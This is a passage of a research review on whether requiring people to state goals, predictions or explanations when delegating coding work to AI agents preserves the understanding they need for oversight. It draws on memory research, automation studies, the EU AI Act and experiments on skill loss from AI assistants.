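# Does making people articulate their requests to AI preserve their understanding of delegated work?

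## What is being asked, and why it matters for oversight

People now hand whole tasks to AI systems but remain responsible for the results. They often end up knowing less about the work than if they had done it themselves, which makes it harder to check, correct or take over. One proposed remedy is to slow people down by having the system ask for a goal, plan, prediction or explanation, in their own words, before it acts or before anyone can use its output. Several fields have evidence on whether this preserves understanding, but they measure rather different things.

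Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop wants customers to be able to enter a discount code at checkout. The developer types a one-line request to an agent, an AI system that can carry out many steps on its own after a single request, such as editing files and running programs. The agent changes nine files and runs the tests, which pass. The developer skims the changes and approves them. A week later, the shop is refunding some customers more than they paid. The agent had recorded each discount on the order as a whole, but the older refund code uses the full price of each item. The developer now has to work this out from code they didn't write.

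This is delegated work because the developer handed over the execution but kept the responsibility. How the repair goes depends on three kinds of knowledge. Understanding of the goal means knowing what one asked for, why, and what would count as success. The developer's understanding of the goal is limited here because they never decided what should happen to a discount when a customer returns one item out of three. Understanding of the result means knowing what the agent produced, how it works and how it would behave if someone changed it. Skill is the ability to do similar work without AI, such as tracing a payment through unfamiliar code. A person can easily have some of these without the rest. A newly hired colleague with fifteen years' experience has the skill but no understanding of this result, while the shop's owner may understand the goal perfectly but lack the skill and any understanding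 of the result.

The shop is invented, but *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a real team in a similar position. Students on an entrepreneurship course were building a software product at speed, and in week eight they stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. They blamed messy code. But when they talked it through with Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should fit together, and nobody had written the reasons down. Storey treats these as separate losses, calling missing understanding in people's heads "cognitive debt" and missing goals and reasons in the documents "intent debt". The distinction matters for friction because a written goal can remain in a file after its author has forgotten it.

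### Four places to put friction

Friction here means a deliberate step that takes the user time or effort before the AI acts or before its output can be used. It can go in four places.

| Where it sits | What the developer would do in the discount-code case | Knowledge it exercises most directly |
|---|---|---|
| A fuller request, before the agent starts | Write down the purpose, the limits and the test of success, including what happens on a refund | Understanding of the goal |
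| An attempt or prediction, before seeing the output | Sketch where the discount should be stored, or predict which files will change | Skill, and some understanding of the result |
| An explanation, after seeing the output | Say in their own words how the discount reaches the final price, and why the agent did it that way | Understanding of the result |
| An approval | Click to allow the changes | Possibly none |

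Software developers already recommend versions of most of these to one another. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly practitioners' articles. Some writers advise a specification that covers goals, constraints and an explicit definition of done. Others form their own solution or expectation before consulting the AI. Several favour "comprehension gates", which hold a change back until its author can explain it, and one describes an agent that quizzes the developer about the generated code and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. The reviewers advise that, before merging a change into the shared code, developers state in their own words what it does and why they chose that approach. The review tested none of these remedies and deliberately did not count how common anything was.

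Unlike the other things a person may be asked for, approval doesn't require articulation, which means putting a goal, plan, prediction or explanation into one's own words. At a permission prompt, the person only answers yes or no to a proposed action. They can click after ten minutes of careful reading or after none, so the click doesn't show how carefully they read.

### The chain the proposal depends on

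For friction to preserve understanding in a way that helps with oversight, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The friction makes the person think.
2. The thinking concerns the right material, meaning whatever they will later need to know.
3. The thinking leaves a lasting trace.
4. The trace helps the person oversee later work.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. The developer might paste a stock paragraph into the goal box, or have another AI system write the explanation. They might think hard about the wording of the "invalid code" message but not about refunds. They might understand the refund problem but forget it within a week. Or they might remember the design perfectly, but another agent has since rewritten that part of the shop. If, for illustration, each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the rest, all four would work only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).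 This is a reason not to treat strong evidence for one step as strong evidence for the proposal.

Research seldom covers the whole chain. Laboratory studies of memory bear on whether thinking leaves a lasting trace, but their participants aren't supervising anything. Experiments with AI tools can show whether people think, and what they understand soon afterwards. Observations of people supervising agents show whether they think about requests for approval at all. Medicine and aviation have used automation long enough to provide some evidence about skill over years, but less about what a person understands of a particular piece of work.

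Making people articulate their requests can also help without giving them a lasting understanding of the work. A fuller request gives the agent more information, so it may handle the refunds correctly even if the developer learned nothing from typing the request. A developer who sketched a design beforehand may immediately notice that the agent's work doesn't match it, but forget the mismatch by evening. Better output, better immediate error detection and lasting understanding are different outcomes, and a study that measures only one of them doesn't show whether the other two occurred.

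### Why an overseer's own knowledge might matter

The best-known argument on this point comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the human operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Both duties require abilities that operators used to maintain through hands-on control. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

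Bainbridge made the same argument about mental skills. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators in manual control also kept a mental picture of the plant's current state, built from their own recent predictions and decisions. They might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to form this picture. Someone who has to take over without warning doesn't have it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

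Bainbridge also describes an early case of friction that failed. Requiring operators to keep a log was a classic way to keep them attentive, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She cited research in which people remembered data better the more they had processed it for meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display that took no thought to read. Her remedy for lost skill was practice, through a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. Her paper therefore gives good reason to think that supervisors lose something they need, but much less reason to think that writing things down would restore it.

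Developers can usually take the time to read code they don't understand, while operators of a chemical plant have to catch up with a process that keeps changing. But developers who delegate still have some lost understanding to make up. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), developers found planted faults faster, on average, in code they had written than in code they had generated by prompting.

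People who use agents heavily describe Bainbridge's problem in their own terms. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with Claude, its AI model. The study describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may atrophy with overuse. One engineer pointed out that tracking down a hard bug by hand involves reading a lot of code unrelated to the bug, which is how one learns how the system works. Engineers miss that reading when Claude goes straight to the problem. The employees were answering their employer without anonymity, so the study is evidence that they worry about losing skills, but it does not measure how much skill they have lost.

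The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems presuppose that overseers need some knowledge. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires providers to supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* of the same text requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the resulting split of responsibility between providers and users asymmetric.

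Neither duty applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for listed sensitive uses, such as employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. An agent writing code for an online shop would normally fall outside both groups. Where the articles do apply, they call for competent overseers but do not prescribe how overseers should stay competent. They also do not require anyone to articulate a goal or an explanation.

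### Whether anyone still needs to understand the result

Bainbridge's operators had to take over because the automation could not handle its own failures. If agents can handle theirs, much of her argument no longer applies. The shop's developer could paste a description of the wrong refunds into the agent and ask for a fix. Some teams already work this way. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer who says that people cannot understand the code when there is a bug, so they give the bug to the AI and then run regression tests, which check that what worked before still works.

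People may leave detail out of their requests partly because recent agents need less of it, not only out of laziness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May 2026, and that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. One Claude model managed software tasks that take a person twelve hours. A later one could work for at least sixteen hours, near the limit of what the evaluation nonprofit METR could then measure. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76%.

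Several engineers in Anthropic's earlier staff study had already concluded that losing some coding skills may not matter. Programmers once managed memory by hand, but most no longer know how and few would go back. One engineer admitted to losing skills but said they could return if needed. Another objected to the phrase "getting rusty" because it implies that coding will someday go back to what it was. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts a division of labour in which agents hold the engineering knowledge and people hold the knowledge of the organisation and its goals. On that view, a developer who asks an agent to add a discount to a shop's software should think harder about what the shop wants from the discount and not spend time learning where the agent stored it.

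How much human understanding matters for oversight depends partly on what automated checks miss. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. But all of those bugs had also got past the engineers who wrote the code and presumably understood it. Automated checks also work best where a machine can tell success from failure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

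The goal and the result may also be hard to separate cleanly. Storey argues that developers' understanding of the problem and their understanding of the system keep correcting each other, and that when AI builds the solution, this exchange stops and their understanding of the problem becomes outdated. Storey's argument is not based on a measurement, but it fits the shop example. Hardly anyone would think to put a refund rule into the request without knowing, or at least asking, how the shop calculates refunds.

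Storey notes that no single developer ever needed to know a whole system, as long as the team together knew enough to change it safely. Some of the writers whom Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed would accept a shallow grasp of throwaway prototypes but insist on strong human ownership of things like payments and logins. One of them says that lost understanding turns "a ten-minute fix" into "a four-hour forensic investigation". If those figures are right, each long search avoided saves 230 minutes. If explaining a change takes the developer ten minutes, explaining every change would save as much time as it takes when one change in 23 would otherwise lead to such a search, provided the explanation is still good enough weeks later to prevent it. If an agent can find the fault in ten minutes unaided, the saving disappears, except for faults that neither the agent nor the tests would recognise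 as faults. The refund error was one of these, and every test passed because nobody had specified what a refund on a discounted order should be.

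## What laboratory research on memory and learning predicts

For decades, psychologists have studied when thinking about something helps people remember it later, mostly using word lists and students in classrooms. Their experiments isolate the difference between producing something and reading it. Making people articulate their requests to AI relies on that difference to preserve their understanding.

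### Remembering what one has produced

The generation effect is the finding that people remember material they produced themselves better than material they read. Slamecka and Graf (1978) named it in *The Generation Effect*. They had noticed that many people believe in learning by doing, but they could find little solid evidence for it. In some earlier experiments, people had made up their own answers and may have chosen words that were easy for them to remember. Slamecka and Graf therefore wanted a task in which people would think of a word themselves, but the experimenters could predict which word it would be.

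In the first experiment, 24 psychology students each went through 100 cards. In the "generate" group, a card might show *rapid* and the letter *f*. The student knew that the second word was a synonym of the first, and said "rapid, fast". In the "read" group, the card showed both words and the student read them aloud. Both groups spoke the same words, but only the generate group had to think of the second one. Afterwards the students saw sets of three words and had to pick the one that came from the cards. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident about their choices. The advantage held in four further experiments, for both recognition and recall. In the experiments that varied whether people were warned about a test, the warning made no difference.

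Generating a word mainly improved people's memory for that word. When Slamecka and Graf tested recognition of the first word in each pair, which everybody had read, generating the second word made no difference. In a later experiment with rhyming pairs such as *save* and *cave*, people recalled 68% of the second words if they had generated them and 61% if they had read them. They recalled 53% of the first words if they had generated the second words and 51% if they had read them. The researchers wanted a larger experiment before ruling out some benefit for the first word.

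A 2007 review by Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies and found that people remembered material they had generated better than material they had read. The average advantage was 0.40 standard deviations, enough to lift an average reader above roughly 65% of other readers. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020) pooled 310 experiments from 126 articles in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*. On average, people remembered 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. If the same held for a specification with ten decisions, a developer who wrote it would remember about one more decision than a developer who read it. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. When the reviewers extrapolated to a study of unlimited size, the estimated difference fell from 10 percentage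 points to 8.

The average conceals a lot of variation:

| What the experiments tested | Remembered after reading | Remembered after generating | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything pooled | 48% | 58% | 10 |
| The item itself | 47% | 59% | 12 |
| Details such as the item's source or location | 62% | 70% | 8 |
| Visual details such as font colour | 59% | 54% | −5 |
| Nonsense words | 44% | 44% | 0 |
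| Same people generate some items and read others | 46% | 60% | 14 |
| Different people generate and read | 50% | 57% | 7 |
| Memory more than a day later | 44% | 61% | 16 |

*Pooled estimates from McCurdy and colleagues. Differences come from the unrounded figures.*

Generating a word made people worse at remembering what it looked like. McCurdy and colleagues favour the explanation that memory depends on how well what people did while learning matches what the test requires. People process a word's meaning when they think of a synonym, and its appearance when they read it. Limited attention may also contribute. The reviewers cite an experiment by Nieznański in which a hard generation task improved memory for the words but worsened memory for where they had come from. Across all the studies, they found no general trade-off of this kind, so it seems to be a risk only in some tasks.

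The advantage was about twice as large when the same people generated some items and read others as when separate groups did each. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had already argued that the mixed design inflates the effect, partly because people may pay more attention to the items they generate. An agent that makes developers explain one change in ten resembles the mixed design, while one that makes them explain every change resembles the design with separate groups. Developers who explain only one change in ten might remember that change very well, but partly because they paid less attention to the other nine.

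The larger advantage after a day or more is encouraging, since the proposal needs understanding to last. But only about 40 of the roughly 800 comparisons involved a delay that long, and "more than a day" is still short compared with how long an online shop operates.

The benefit of generating material also depends on what people already know. Generating nonsense words didn't help people remember them. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found a benefit for familiar compounds such as "cheesecake" but none for unfamiliar ones such as "cheese ketchup", and concluded that the item has to form an integrated unit. This could be a problem for people who delegate work they couldn't do themselves, because much of what the agent produces may not form integrated units for them. Generating can still help people learn new material, but they probably need something familiar to connect it to. *A Generation Advantage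 for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* reports a benefit for made-up words when people learned them as names for ordinary English nouns, and Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) list trivia questions and mathematical problems among the materials that show the effect.

### Guessing first and explaining afterwards

Thinking of a synonym for *rapid* is easy because the answer is already in memory, and Slamecka and Graf pointed out that their participants only retrieved words they knew rather than learning anything new. A developer who asks an agent for a discount feature usually doesn't know how the agent will build it, so asking the developer to predict the design is more like asking a student to answer a question before the lesson.

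Psychologists call guessing before seeing the answer pretesting, and it can help even when the guess is wrong. McCurdy and colleagues describe work by Metcalfe and Kornell in which sixth-graders and college students learned new information better if they first tried to produce it than if they only read it. This held even when their answers were wrong, as long as they then got the right ones. In a 2018 experiment, Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge found that people learned geography facts better when they predicted the answer than when they saw it first and evaluated it afterwards. People's pupils widened at unexpected answers, a sign of surprise, only if they had made a prediction first, and people with a stronger response learned more. On this account, someone who reads a finished solution can easily feel that it is about what they would have expected, unless they have already written down a different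 expectation.

Generating answers may be no better than reading them if nobody corrects the wrong ones. In the first of the 1978 experiments, people typically failed on only 6% of the words, and the researchers left those failures out of the scoring. Few tasks that people delegate are so easy to get right. Suppose that people remember 59% of the answers they generate correctly and 47% of those they read, as in the table, and that they learn nothing when they fail and never see the answer. They would then have to generate about four in five answers correctly just to do as well as people who read them all. The result could be even worse, because people might remember their wrong answers.

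Self-explanation means explaining material to oneself in order to learn it. A student reading about the heart might stop after each sentence to explain what the text leaves out, such as why a valve has to close at that moment. Bisra and colleagues pooled 64 research reports in 2018 and found that prompting learners to explain improved their results by 0.55 standard deviations on average. Self-explanation is closer to what an overseer needs than memory for single words, since a good explanation connects causes with effects, and people use those connections to predict what a change to the system would do. However, the learners were studying worked examples, texts or problems, not working through a queue of changes under time pressure.

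Explaining also shows people what they don't know. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. The researchers called the original overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth". It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals or procedures such as cooking pasta.

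One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to pair a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a shop's developer who enters a discount code at checkout and sees the price fall knows how to use the feature, and this may well feel like knowing how it works.

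The effect of explaining seems to depend heavily on what people explain. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes the summary of a study by Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman, who asked people about political policies they supported or opposed. Explaining in detail how a policy would work reduced people's confidence that they understood it and moderated their attitudes. Listing reasons for their preference did neither. A request to an agent mostly contains preferences and reasons, so a developer could explain well why the shop needs discount codes without discovering that they don't know how it calculates refunds.

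The drop in confidence may be less specific than it looks, though. In three experiments, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that after people tried to explain one thing, they also rated their understanding of unrelated things lower. For example, after struggling to explain a zipper, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. So trying to explain something may make people feel generally ignorant without showing them what they don't understand. This could still help with oversight, since a developer who feels less sure of themselves may look at the code again. But they might look in the wrong place, and feeling less sure doesn't by itself improve their understanding.

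### Learning more while feeling that one learns less

Guessing, explaining and generating all slow people down. Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls such conditions "desirable difficulties" if they make learning slower or harder now but improve later memory or transfer, the use of what one has learned in a new situation. Bjork separates performance, what someone can do during practice, from learning, what they can still do later. The two can move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Mulligan and Peterson that McCurdy and colleagues describe, people who had read a list of words recalled more of it immediately than people who had generated the words. Two days later, the people who had generated the words had forgotten much less and were slightly ahead.

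A difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the knowledge to overcome it. An experienced developer who is asked to sketch where the discount should be stored can work it out in a few minutes. Somebody who has never worked with a database may type anything to get past the same question, and learn nothing. Difficulty also doesn't help by itself. In the studies that compared easy and hard generation tasks, McCurdy and colleagues found an advantage over reading of 18 points for the easy tasks and 17 for the hard ones. The studies had no common measure of effort, so this doesn't settle whether effort matters, but it gives little support to the idea that a tedious form must help people learn.

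Learners often can't tell which method is working. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For two classes in the twelfth week of term, they randomly assigned students to one of two rooms. In one room, an experienced lecturer explained the material and solved sample problems while the students followed along. In the other, students first tried the same problems in small groups, helped by an instructor, and then received the same full solution as the lecture group. Both rooms used identical handouts and slides. The groups switched methods for the second class. One class covered balanced forces and the other covered fluids.

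At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned and then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those in the lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Of 17 students interviewed, 15 said the active classes felt disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. They took the effort as a sign that they weren't learning. A smooth lecture gave them fewer chances to find out what they didn't understand.

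This experiment is a good model for one kind of friction, since the main difference between the rooms was whether students tried a problem before seeing its solution. It also included the correction that students need after guessing. But the students took the test right after class, so the experiment didn't measure how much they remembered a month later. Students in the active rooms also got help while they worked, and the instructor still spent about half of the class time explaining, which is much more support than a text box that asks for a prediction offers.

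The mismatch between how much students feel they learn and how much they actually learn isn't universal. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little, which fits the Harvard result. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found that medical students felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The paper's explanation is that these students were further along in their studies and may have been better judges of their own learning. Deslauriers and colleagues also found that the feeling of learning tracked test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics.

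Experienced developers may therefore be better than first-year students at judging whether an explanation step teaches them anything, but user satisfaction is still weak evidence. If a company adds a prediction step to its agent and users call it a waste of time and ask to switch it off, the step may be useless, or it may be teaching them more than they realize, as active learning did at Harvard. The company would have to test what users know to find out. Telling users about this mismatch might make them more willing to accept the step. In a later physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start presenting these results, and over 65% of students said at the end of the semester that they felt more positive about the effectiveness of active learning.

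### Predictions for delegated work

The predictions below are extrapolations from studies of word lists and classroom learning. They assume that producing part of a piece of delegated work benefits people in roughly the same way as producing a synonym or attempting a physics problem.

On that assumption, a fuller request should mainly strengthen memory for the goal. Suppose the developer writes, "If a customer returns one item, refund that item's share of the discounted price." They should remember this rule better than if they had approved the same sentence drafted by the agent. But the agent works out where to store the discount and which older code depends on it. The developer doesn't generate those choices, and generating information mostly improves memory for that information. The benefit may extend to closely related facts, as it did to the source and location of words. Even so, writing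 the request would probably improve understanding of the result less than understanding of the goal.

The wording of the form could matter too. McCurdy and colleagues found that, in recall tests without cues, people remembered 48% of the words when the task had left them largely free to choose, 35% when it had given them a rule to follow, and 30% when it had also given them part of the word. A form may therefore weaken memory if it supplies most of the answer, for example through menus or a half-finished sentence. But if the form is just an empty box, a developer who never thinks of refunds won't write anything about them and so has nothing to remember. Asking "What should happen when a customer returns one discounted item?" and leaving the answer entirely to the developer seems the best compromise.

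Friction in the form of questions about the solution should do more to help people understand the result. Before seeing the code, the developer might predict that the agent will store a separate discount for each item. If the agent has instead recorded one discount for the whole order, the mismatch should be memorable and might lead the developer to ask which format the refund code needs. This depends on the developer comparing the prediction with the code, which is easy to skip when the tests have passed. People who know little about the system will get most predictions wrong, so correction matters even more for them.

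A required explanation should work best if it concerns the mechanism. A developer can answer "Why is this change needed?" by repeating the reasons for the request, and listing reasons did not expose ignorance in the study of political attitudes. "How does the shop calculate the refund after this change?" is harder to answer without looking at the code. Someone has to check the answer, because a developer can write a fluent but wrong explanation. If the tool accepts any answer longer than fifty characters, writing one may only help the developer remember a mistake. If another AI wrote the explanation, the developer would only be reading again.

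Typing more words should achieve little if the words require no new thought. In the first 1978 experiment, the read group said every word aloud, as the generate group did, but remembered less. Retyping the agent's summary or pasting in a standard list of requirements is closer to what the read group did, as is what the plant operators in Bainbridge's paper did when they filled in their logs without noticing the numbers. Clicking "approve" takes even less effort. People who read carefully before they click may still remember something from the reading, since readers in the pooled experiments remembered nearly half of what they saw.

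These predictions are more about the direction of the effect than its size. A word in a memory experiment has one right answer and takes about four seconds to study, while a change to nine files may have several reasonable explanations and take half an hour to understand. Remembering a design decision is also only part of understanding it. A developer could recall that the discount belongs to the whole order without realising what this means for refunds. The physics tests and the self-explanation research come closer to such understanding, but their participants were there to learn, while developers who hand work to an agent mostly want it done.

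Laboratory studies may understate the benefit in one respect. The generation effect was somewhat larger when people weren't trying to learn (about 12 percentage points) than when they were (about 9). People who generated words remembered about 58% of them in both cases, but readers remembered less when they weren't trying to learn. People who skim an agent's output are usually in the same position as those readers, because they rarely try to memorise work they delegate.

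Experiments with AI tools have begun to test these predictions. If writing a detailed request improved people's knowledge of the resulting code as much as explaining the code does, the match between what people produce and what they later know would matter less than experiments with word lists suggest. If neither activity improved that knowledge, even when someone corrected people's mistakes, the generation effect would be a poor guide to delegated work.

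## Experiments comparing delegated work with work done by hand

Requiring people to articulate their requests can restore only the knowledge they lose by delegating, so the size of that loss limits how much the requirement can help. To measure the loss, researchers have let some people use AI for a task, made others do most of the work themselves, and then tested everyone without AI. Some tests covered a skill the task was meant to teach, and others covered the code each person had just handed in.

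### Skill after working with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers learning Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, one of them a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. Participants knew there would be a quiz, but were told to work on the programs as fast as possible.

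The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so the average AI user scored below roughly 77% of those who coded by hand. With only 26 people in each group, a rough 95% range for the gap in standard deviations is 0.2 to 1.3, so the true loss could be slight or very large. Participants took the quiz straight after the task, so the gap might have grown or shrunk later.

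The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some people in the group spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which matter most for oversight. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to break the quiz down this way, but they plausibly attribute the result to the errors people ran into during the task. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Developers without AI also ran into more errors involving Trio's own concepts, which they had to understand to get their programs working.

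Some AI users did well. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns. The four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. Four others began with a question or two but ended up delegating all the code (35%), and four kept asking the assistant to fix or check their work (24%). Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves (65%). Three asked for code together with an explanation (68%), and two had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about that code (86%).

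The twelve people who asked about concepts or explanations averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. Asking for explanations may not have cancelled the loss, though, because people chose how to work, and those who asked about concepts may have been stronger or more interested. Comparing the better half of one group with the whole of the other also makes AI use look better, and the best result comes from two people.

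Shen and Tamkin suggest that composing a question may itself help people learn, because the recordings show participants rereading the instructions and rewriting their questions, sometimes for minutes. They didn't test this idea, and these observations are the closest their experiment comes to studying articulation. The four people who averaged 24% had each sent between 5 and 15 messages, so writing a lot to the assistant was clearly not enough. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, as the laboratory research would predict.

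About half of the AI group did at least some of this retyping. Excluding them, the software engineer Goedecke estimates in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that the AI users were about 25% faster than the people without AI. He also argues that faster workers get more tasks to learn from. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would learn as much overall by finishing a third more tasks. That could well be true of skill, but it doesn't apply to understanding a particular result, since building three other features wouldn't teach the shop's developer how refunds work.

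Larger experiments suggest a smaller loss, at least for a skill people already have. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, gave some of the people an AI assistant that already had the answers, and removed it for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The AI group then solved 71% and the control group 77%, a smaller gap of 0.20 standard deviations.

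### Understanding of one's own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students about code they had just submitted. The students had built a web game called "zic-zac-zoe", a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board where each player places two symbols per turn. Half of them, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their files, displayed each change for review and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their files and gave only syntax help, in short answers or generic snippets of at most five lines. The researchers did not tell the students that they would be tested afterwards.

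Each student then answered 12 questions that an AI model had tailored to that student's code. The students could not look at their files, apart from the snippets included in some questions.

| What the student had to do | Agent users | Chatbot users | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out which functions and page elements were in their code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Recognise their own code next to an equivalent version | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
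| Choose the purpose of a piece of their code | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what a change to their code would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Across all four kinds of question, agent users got about 67% right and chatbot users about 84%, a difference of two questions in twelve, or more than 0.80 standard deviations. Agent users scored lower even though they had the summaries and the display of changes to help them.

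The recognition result is the most dramatic in the table but probably the least important for oversight. Agent users scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they barely recognized their own code. But an overseer seldom needs to know which of two equivalent versions is in the file, and not knowing what a piece of code is for is a more serious problem.

The groups showed no gap in predicting the effect of a change, which counts against the claim that agents destroy understanding, because such predictions are a central part of understanding a result. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not how the code worked. Both groups got about a quarter of these questions wrong, so they weren't trivial. Students may have answered them using general coding skill, since they could see the code and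 a typical question asked what would happen if a loop skipped the last row of the board. But the questions about purpose also displayed code, and agent users did worse on those.

The groups differed in more than whether they wrote the code. Agent users' JavaScript files, which held most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, so agent users had about 50% more code to remember. They also finished sooner and so spent less time with it. Balepur and colleagues checked whether chatbot users had got easier questions because their games were less complete, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how well each game worked.

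People who work with AI can also lose track of who decided what. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that they were worse at recalling which creative contributions were their own, especially when they had mixed their work with the AI's, and that they were overconfident in their recall. The shop's developer, for example, might remember choosing a refund rule that the agent had made up.

Oertel and colleagues found a smaller loss. They had 35 people write one program by hand and another with a chat assistant, then look for faults that the researchers had planted in both. People found 88.5% of the faults in their handwritten code, 80% in the code they had generated, and 66.9% in a third program they had never seen. So people who prompted for their code kept about 60% of the advantage that writing it by hand gave them over seeing it for the first time. The assistant also saved them about ten minutes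 of programming, while the later search took only 30 seconds longer. It would take about twenty such searches to use up the time saved, though people would also miss more faults. The programs were tiny, and the assistant was a fairly weak model that often needed correcting. People had to read its code to correct it, and they would have less reason to read the code of a capable agent.

Two studies found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they finished the first subtask in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 7.86 out of 15 on comprehension of the application without Copilot and 7.27 with it. Fifteen people are too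 few to rule out a moderate loss, and everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application a little. But the students got only about half the points even after working by hand, so half an hour of manual work in an unfamiliar codebase doesn't guarantee much understanding either. According to Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, also found no major difference overall among 21 people, though those who let the AI direct the work struggled with comprehension.

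### Extending the code without the agent

Balepur and colleagues gave the students 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their games. Agent users should have had trouble with this if they understood less, but the two groups scored about the same. Everyone now had the chatbot, so former agent users had to write the code themselves.

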